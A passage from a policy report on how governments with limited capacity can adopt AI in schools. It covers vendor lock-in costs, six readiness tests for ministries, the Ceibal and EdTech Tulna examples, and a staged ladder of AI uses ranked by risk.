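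A private vendor could make the same mistake. But a ministry can at least fine a vendor, sue it or leave, whereas few ministries will punish themselves. The same risk applies to the copies of pupils' records that a ministry takes from an AI company every term. If officials store them on a shared drive with no password, they have only moved the danger from the company to the ministry.

India also has a large software industry and organisations like EkStep. Most low-capacity states have neither, and the 150 or so stale or broken platforms in EdTech Hub's mapping are a better guide to what they could expect if they built their own. Adopting shared open-source code is more realistic for them than writing their own, though they would still have to pay for hosting, security and updates every year.

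### When dependence is the cheaper choice

Reducing dependence costs money too, and much of that cost is the same for a small country as for a large one. Suppose that running an independent platform costs $1.5 million a year, whatever the number of pupils, and that a dependent ministry would pay its vendor the full $3 a pupil extra. The two costs are equal when the number of pupils is

F × T / S = $1,500,000 × 4 / $12 = 500,000

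where F is the yearly cost of independence. A ministry with 100,000 pupils would be spending $1.5 million to avoid a premium of at most $300,000. It should probably accept the dependence and use the difference for something else.

In the simplest model that Farrell and Klemperer describe, companies know that a locked-in customer will be profitable, so they compete by offering a discount at the start. The discount equals the later premium, so the customer pays the same in total as if switching were free. *Switching Costs and Equilibrium Prices* (2012), a discussion paper from the research network CEPR, finds that switching costs make a market more competitive if it was already very competitive, and less competitive if it was not. AI companies are currently competing hard for national agreements, so a small state may be able to get a very good price by committing to one of them.

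The first-year discount can't exceed the normal price, though. If the service normally costs $5 a pupil, giving it away for a year is worth $5, not the $12 that the vendor could later recover. The vendor might spend some of the remaining $7 on extras, as Intel did when it added donated machines and teacher training to its laptops for Libya, or on marketing, which does nothing for pupils. The minister who gets the discount may also leave a successor to pay the premium.

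A ministry can prevent most later price rises with a contract clause that fixes the later price, agreed while companies are still competing for its pupils. The early discount is likely to compensate the ministry only for higher prices, not for other kinds of dependence. The simple model of a discount followed by a higher price assumes that the vendor will still be operating when the higher price is due. Edmodo's free users had paid nothing for years and had probably come out ahead in money, but when it closed they had five weeks to rebuild their courses. In a small country, an official can take a full copy of pupils' records each term in a few hours, so the ministry has little reason to leave the only copy with the vendor.

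## What a government must be able to do before adopting AI at scale

A ministry can limit its dependence on a vendor with fairly simple measures, such as copying pupils' records every term. But someone in government has to do this work, and many earlier rollouts went wrong because nobody did jobs of this kind. Six such jobs come up repeatedly. Before it signs anything with an AI company, a ministry can test whether it can do them by trying each one on a programme it already runs.

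| Job | Where it went wrong | A test the ministry can set itself |
|---|---|---|
| State the purpose | El Salvador announced Grok for a million pupils without a plan for measuring learning | Three officials, asked separately, name the same problem and the same result that would end the programme |
| Test a product | Kenya inspected its trial tablets only after delivery | Within a month, teachers collect 300 real pupils' questions and mark a chatbot's answers without the supplier's help |
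| Write and manage a contract | An American city discovered that its contract allowed five support calls | Within a day, an official finds the contract for the largest system in schools and says when it ends and what renewal costs |
| Watch use and harm | Auditors had to tell Malaysia that under 5 per cent of pupils used its learning platform | Within a week, staff phone 30 schools picked at random and compare the answers with the supplier's figures |
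| Enforce | Kenya's auditors found no evidence that the supplier had replaced the defective tablets | Officials can name a supplier whose goods they rejected, or whose payment they withheld, in the past five years |
| Leave | Teachers on Edmodo's free version had five weeks to move | The ministry switches a service off for a week in 20 schools, and teaching continues |

Thirty phone calls give only a rough answer. If half the schools say they used the programme that week, the margin of error is

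1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 30) ≈ 0.18

so the true national share is probably between a third and two-thirds. That is too wide to tell 50 per cent from 60, but it would expose a supplier who reports 90. Staff can test the reporting of harm in the same week by asking a teacher in a remote school to report an invented dangerous answer, then timing how long the report takes to reach someone who could act on it.

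The enforcement test is based on a ministry's past record because almost any ministry will promise to be strict in future. Officials who have never sent back a delivery of broken desks are unlikely to enforce a contract against Google. If nobody notices during the week without the service, hardly anyone was using it, and the ministry can stop paying for it.

### How much capacity exists now

Most of the evidence on present capacity concerns the civil service in general, not education ministries. Chowdhury and Das report that in Bangladesh, new regulatory bodies begin with officials on loan from other ministries, and major government databases cannot exchange information. Nigeria has data protection rules modelled on Europe's, but Srinivasan and Twinomugisha found gaps in how the country applies them, particularly in schools. Some Indian states include data clauses in their contracts with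 education companies but enforce them to varying degrees.

Money limits all of this. *Building State Capability*, a 2017 book by Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock, cites figures showing that Afghanistan's government had about $10 a year to spend on each citizen from its own revenue and $105 with foreign aid, compared with $17,554 for the American government.

Indices that rank whole countries are less informative than their precise scores suggest. *Looking Like a State* (Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews, 2012) uses three indicators of state capacity for 2008 to calculate how long each country would need, at its average pace since independence, to match Singapore. The three estimates are 640, 583 and 4,080 years for Haiti, and 168, 600 and 164 years for Côte d'Ivoire. The estimates for the same country in the same year differ so much that a country's place in such a ranking depends heavily on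 which indicator is used.

Another fault of AI readiness indices is that they reward documents. The 2024 edition of the Government AI Readiness Index, from the British consultancy Oxford Insights, gave points for having a national AI strategy. A government can earn those points even if the office its strategy promised has not opened, as in Ghana and Rwanda. The AGILE Index covers only 40 countries and so leaves out most poor states. A minister would learn more from phoning schools for an afternoon than from any of these scores.

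### Copying the form without the function

Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock use the term "isomorphic mimicry" for institutions that look like working ones but do not do their job. They borrow it from sociologists who study why organisations come to resemble each other. In the Solomon Islands, an international mission built a modern courthouse and jail after a period of violence. The courthouse was used twice in its first year, while magistrates seldom visited and a backlog of 800 cases kept growing.

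Mozambique had a milder form of this problem. Its government rewrote its laws on public money and installed an advanced information system, and it scored higher on donors' criteria than every African country except South Africa and Mauritius. On the same criteria, it averaged a B for its laws and formal systems but a C for putting them into practice. Officials in the spending ministries told researchers that nobody had asked them what kind of system they needed.

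Pritchett and colleagues argue that organisations copy the appearance of successful ones because of incentives, not stupidity or bad faith. An organisation can win support by getting results or by resembling organisations elsewhere that do. Where nobody measures results, resemblance is safer, because managers are less likely to be blamed for failing with international best practice than with an unfamiliar method. Donors encourage this, since they can count new laws and training sessions at the end of a year more easily than they can measure better services.

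AI strategies fit the description. Bangladesh's policy provides for mandatory impact assessments, a national language model and an oversight committee with powers like a court's, on top of its seven regulatory bodies. Chowdhury and Das write that it reads like something from Brussels. In an earlier case, several Indian states copied other countries' laws to create independent electricity regulators, which were supposed to resist political pressure and set prices high enough to cover costs. According to *Building State Capability*, they did not, because the states lacked the professional norms and political history that had made such regulators work elsewhere.

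A strategy can be more than an imitation even if its office has not opened. Rwanda's policy concentrates on a few problems, such as access to health care and farm productivity. The share of Rwandans using the internet also rose from 26 per cent in 2020 to 62 per cent in 2024. A fairer test of a strategy is to ask officials for one decision in the past year that would have gone differently without it.

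### Loading an institution too early

The companion idea is premature load bearing, which means giving an institution tasks before it can carry them out. A papier-mâché bridge may look perfect until a lorry drives onto it. *Building State Capability* contrasts this with an old way of bridging a gorge, in which an archer shoots a thread across and people on the far side use it to pull over a string, then a rope, then a steel cable. A heavy load hung on the string would break it, and both would be lost.

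Failed reforms do lasting damage. Officials given an impossible task learn to complete the paperwork instead, and written rules gradually stop affecting what people do. Each failure also makes it harder for people to believe in the next reform. In Afghanistan, the government set up a land survey department in 1963 with American money and heavy American support. By 1977 it had surveyed about 45 per cent of landowners and had not issued a single title deed. Some thirty years later, a new national strategy promised to start registering land titles nationwide by the end of 2008.

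Bangladesh's impact assessments could also overwhelm the officials responsible for them. If each assessment took two officials three weeks, a dozen officials working on nothing else could complete about 100 a year. Those would have to cover every high-risk AI system in every sector of a country of more than 170 million people. Once more systems than that need assessment, officials will either stop approving them or start approving them unread. An education ministry that launches an AI tutor nationally puts a similar load on its technology unit, which has to test the product, manage the contract and answer every school's complaints in the same month.

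The idea is much easier to apply after a programme has failed than before. There is no standard measure of how demanding a task is or how much a ministry can handle, so almost any failed programme can look premature in hindsight. The six tests are a crude attempt to judge in advance whether a ministry is ready for a task.

### Ceibal, an agency that grew into the job

Uruguay's Ceibal is the best-known example of a public body that can do most of the six jobs. It began in 2007 as the country's laptop programme, and it is a better model as an institution than as a learning programme, since the laptops had no measurable effect on how far pupils went in school. In *Transformando la educación a través del uso inteligente de la tecnología*, a World Bank study, Molina, Cobo and colleagues (2024) credit much of Ceibal's survival to its design, which places it outside the national school administration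 with its own governing body and budget.

In law it is a "non-state public" body, which serves a public purpose with public money but does not belong to a ministry. Uruguay's parliament, the Asamblea General, created it under another name in *Ley Nº 18.640* (2010) and later renamed it. The programme had already been running for more than two years, so Uruguay was giving legal form to something that already worked, which is the opposite of mimicry.

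Ceibal's board is largely unpaid, and according to Ministerio de Educación y Cultura (2025) it includes two delegates from the education ministry, one of whom chairs it. Ministers therefore have a say, and the presidency changes with politics. The president resigned in February 2025 and the government put forward a successor that month, but in March, after a change of government, the ministry had a different president in place. Many ministries lose their knowledge of a programme when its leadership changes like this, but the new president, Fiorella Haim, had been Ceibal's general manager when the World Bank team visited a year earlier.

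Ceibal gets its money through its own line in the national budget. One transfer recorded by the Ministerio de Economía y Finanzas added 62 million pesos, roughly $1.5 million, after the state's audit court raised no objection. That is a small part of Ceibal's costs. It delivered 2.9 million laptops and tablets between 2007 and the end of 2023, or nearly 180,000 a year. At $200 each, the devices alone would cost about $35 million a year, or $45 for each of the 778,000 people who use its school networks.

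Ceibal's staff know more about technology than most ministries' staff do. The ten people the World Bank team thanked for their help include heads of telecommunications, research, teacher training, and data and behavioural science. Ceibal tests devices before buying them, often until they break, and buys from several suppliers. It also runs its own experiments. In a 2023 trial with about 30,000 pupils, Ceibal and the Behavioural Insights Team, a British research company, texted teachers about their pupils' attendance. Absences among at-risk pupils from poor backgrounds fell by 6.8 per cent, at a cost of about $2.50 for each extra day of school. IDB's *Innovando en educación a través de las ciencias del comportamiento* describes other trials, including one in which messages to teachers raised weekly use of the maths platform Matific. Ceibal's foundation and the national research agency have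 also funded outside research together since 2015 (ANII, 2026).

Ceibal's approach to AI has been narrow so far. In 2025 it was preparing a writing assistant through a tender run by the Organisation of Ibero-American States (OEI). OEI's answers to bidders' questions set tight limits (OEI, 2025). Pupils would use the assistant in class in 2026. It would not need its own messaging, because teachers and pupils could already write to each other on CREA, Ceibal's learning platform. Every task would be argumentative writing based on fixed templates. A ministry can test a tool like that because it knows in advance what pupils will ask the tool to do.

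Even so, Ceibal relies on outsiders for some of its work. PowerSchool, an American company, supplies CREA, and Ceibal (2022) advertised for an outside consultant to help with information security and keeping its services running in an emergency.

Other countries can copy Ceibal's law quickly, but it is the least important part of the programme. Uruguay returned every misaddressed letter in the postal experiment, a sign of the unusually reliable civil service its new agency could draw on. The agency has only about 3,000 public schools and colleges to connect. Udelar's *Virtualidad e inteligencia artificial* (2026), a paper from the country's main public university, attributes Uruguay's readiness for AI to almost two decades of steady policy. Spending $45 a pupil would also take nearly half the education budget of a country that spends $100 on each child.

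Kenya shows that a separate agency isn't enough. Its tablet programme also had one, the ICT Authority, but the authority's own list of schools with devices includes more schools in Kisii than exist there. An independent agency may be harder to supervise in a state with weak auditing. A poorer country might do better to copy Ceibal's habits, such as testing a few tablets until they break before buying thousands, rather than its legal status.

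### Shared product standards in India

Ministries without Ceibal's staff can share the work of judging products. EdTech Tulna is an Indian project by the technical university IIT Bombay and the nonprofit Central Square Foundation. It publishes standards for education software, and trained reviewers rate products on content, teaching method, and technology and design. A state government can put the standards in its tenders instead of writing its own, and small companies can see from them what buyers will look for.

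Tulna's ratings partly answer the objection that schools buying AI have to check its safety themselves. But a chatbot needs a new review whenever its model changes. A good rating also means that experts approve of the product, which is weaker evidence than a trial. Indian officials and companies told Srinivasan and Twinomugisha that they still had no common framework for AI in education, and that the number of tools made competing claims hard to compare. Tulna's standards would need a section on chatbot behaviour, with secret test questions that reviewers put to each new version.

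### The case for building capacity first

Chowdhury and Das argue that governments need four foundations before they adopt AI: databases that can exchange information, one well-funded regulator with real authority, trained civil servants, and a focus on two or three sectors. They do not tell governments to ignore the harms in the meantime, but they warn that rules without staff to enforce them mislead citizens into thinking they are protected.

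Whether waiting pays depends on how much the preparation improves the odds. Suppose that a ministry is planning for the next T years, that a programme launched now has a chance p of working, and that w years of preparation would raise the chance to q. Launching now gives more years of a working programme if

p × T > q × (T − w)

If a ministry is planning over ten years and preparation would take two, starting now is better only if the chance of success now is more than 80 per cent of what it would be after preparation. If preparation would raise the chance from 30 to 50 per cent, waiting is better, with four expected years of a working programme against three. If it would raise the chance only from 45 to 50 per cent, starting now is better. This calculation leaves out the money lost if the programme fails and the damage to the next reform, which are both reasons to wait a little longer than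 it suggests.

The strongest argument against waiting for general state capacity comes from the researchers who warned about loading institutions too early. At the pace they measured, the 15 weakest states would need an average of 672 years to match Singapore, so waiting means never starting. They also doubt that training would speed things up. *Building State Capability* compares training seminars to bicycle lessons for people who never get on a bicycle. When Indian researchers surveyed rural schools in 1996, teacher absence was 48 per cent. The government then launched a large national programme that paid for more teachers, more training and better buildings, but preliminary figures from a return survey in 2008 showed that absence was still 48 per cent. Officials may know how to do a job but work for an organisation that gives them no reason to do it.

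### The case for adopting in stages

If organisations learn by doing, a ministry should start with something small. *Building State Capability* describes its version of this approach, problem-driven iterative adaptation, in which officials pick a problem of their own, try a solution, look at the result and try again. Srinivasan and Twinomugisha apply much the same idea to AI, advising governments to begin with small pilots in different kinds of school and to decide beforehand what evidence would lead them to expand or stop.

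The World Bank advocates what its president, Ajay Banga, calls "small AI", practical tools that do one task and run on ordinary devices. In the Bank's *The binding constraint on AI in education is not technology*, Jaime Saavedra, its human development director for Latin America, describes a project in an unnamed country where teachers needed questions in which each wrong answer points to a particular misunderstanding. Four teachers wrote examples based on real classroom mistakes, and Claude Code, an Anthropic tool that carries out written instructions, read the 225-page national textbook and produced 3,950 more questions. The work took six weeks, and experts reviewed the results and discarded the bad ones.

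Saavedra argues against waiting because the alternative was no questions at all, and teachers would have gone on starting the year by guessing what each pupil knew. That is a fair point, and it applies to many jobs in a ministry. But the account doesn't include an error rate or show that pupils learned more. If four people reviewed all the questions in those six weeks, each got through about 33 a day, which leaves about 15 minutes per question and no time for other work. The AI's task was small, but Claude Code relies on a frontier model on the company's servers. Still, the ministry depends on the company only slightly, since it would keep the questions if the company disappeared.

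Small projects often fail to expand. *Building State Capability* describes promising reforms in India as bubbles that rise and vanish, often when the civil servant behind them moves to another post, so a country can have many good pilots and never improve. Politicians may also skip stages, as Kenya's government did with its contract teachers. Learning in stages therefore works only if the ministry can refuse to move a project to the next stage.

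### The case for borrowing or pooling capacity

Some of the six jobs cost a small country as much as a large one, so countries can save by sharing them. For example, marking 30,000 test answers takes teachers about 1,500 hours. If ten French-speaking countries agreed on most of the questions, each would need about 150 hours, plus some for its own curriculum. Countries also share languages, which affect both the price and the quality of an AI tutor. Srinivasan and Twinomugisha report that models need about five times as many tokens for a sentence in Hindi or Bengali as in English.

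Cai and Guan (2026), in *The Differentiated Global South*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, propose several ways for countries to pool their efforts. Countries in a region would accept each other's testing tools, an international fund would pay for capacity, and agreements with foreign partners would include clauses against lock-in. They judge such help by whether a country ends up able to evaluate models and regulate purchases, which is a better standard than conference attendance. These are still proposals, so a ministry signing a contract next month cannot use them. It can use UNICEF's evaluations in six countries and the World Bank's advice, though the Bank lends for technology and so is not the most neutral judge of whether to buy it.

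A government can also lose borrowed capacity when the organisation that supplied it leaves. Pritchett and colleagues warn about "cocooning", in which donors protect their project with a special unit, better pay and separate accounts. The project succeeds, but the ministry does not change. Afghanistan's land survey had plenty of borrowed expertise.

The three positions conflict less when applied to one job at a time. A regional body can test products and draft contracts for every country, because this work is technical and much the same everywhere. It cannot decide what problem a country's schools have, phone those schools to check on them, withhold a payment or keep lessons going when the service stops. A ministry has to do these things itself, and it probably learns them only by practising on something less important than maths lessons for a million children.

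### A ladder of uses

Uses of AI in education differ in whom a bad answer could harm and whether an adult sees the answer first. Srinivasan and Twinomugisha suggest that suppliers of low-risk tools, such as lesson planners, certify their own products subject to spot checks, and that high-risk tools need advance government approval, with a decision within 15 to 30 days. A ministry can rank uses by risk, start with the lowest, and move to the next only when it can carry out the tasks that use requires.

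| Use | Jobs the ministry must be able to do | Evidence for moving up |
|---|---|---|
| Office work, such as summarising school visit reports | State the purpose; compare the results with what staff produce | In a blind comparison, staff rate the AI's work as good as their own, and the errors are ones they would catch |
| Lesson planning by teachers | Also watch use; manage a simple contract | After a term, phone calls show that teachers still use the tool, and a sample of plans contains few mistakes |
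| Supervised tutoring in class | All six, and hire assistants and pay them on time | In 50 schools, sessions take place and serious mistakes stay rare; then, in about 200 schools, a lottery shows that pupils learn more |
| Pupils using a tutor alone | All six, with a data protection office behind the ministry | Pupils do at least as well in exams without AI, and reports of harm reach someone at any hour |

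A hypothetical ministry with a million pupils and three officials in its technology unit might get mixed results on the six tests. The officials agree on the purpose, teachers mark 300 answers in three weeks, and the calls to schools go well. But finding the contract for the pupil records system takes nine days, nobody can remember the ministry withholding a payment, and it has never switched off a system.

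This ministry can start using AI for office work at once. It might take 200 school visit reports, as Saavedra suggests, and have an AI tool and the usual staff each summarise which schools need help. It could add lesson planning in September, which would mostly give official support to something that is already happening. Srinivasan and Twinomugisha interviewed teachers in Indian and Nigerian cities who were planning lessons with free chatbots and said it took minutes instead of hours.

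The ministry can use the lesson-planning contract to practise the three jobs it failed at. It can borrow standard clauses, file the contract where anyone can find it, hold back a payment if the supplier's usage report is late, and do without the tool for one week each term. It should also ask who the supplier depends on. Several Nigerian companies built their AI products on free credits from firms such as Google and Microsoft, and some worry about what will happen when the credits run out.

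If the tests go better the following January, the ministry can open supervised tutoring in 50 schools. A trial of that size is too small to detect a gain of 0.10 SD, so officials should judge it on whether sessions happened, how many serious mistakes teachers found and whether reports of harm reached them. Measuring learning has to wait for a rollout phased by lottery in about 200 schools. At this pace the tutor would reach the whole country in the fifth or sixth year, when the minister who started it will probably have left. That is much slower than the two years xAI announced for El Salvador, but a country that passes all six tests at the start could skip the first two steps.

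The ladder sorts uses by who could be harmed, so a few kinds of office work belong near the top. A program that predicts which pupils will drop out, or marks the exam that decides who moves up a grade, can do a child lasting damage even though children never interact with it. Srinivasan and Twinomugisha put both among the uses that need advance approval.

Pupils using a tutor alone is the hardest case, because they already do it on their own phones. There is little evidence for making this use official. In all three African trials, pupils used the tutor at set times in school, and the Turkish pupils who practised with an ordinary chatbot did worse in the exam. A ministry that gives pupils accounts also takes on responsibility for what happens when a child types something alarming late at night and no teacher is there to see it. Most low-capacity states should probably not take this step yet.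 They can still ask pupils every year, anonymously, which chatbots they use and what for, as Estonia did before it began negotiating.
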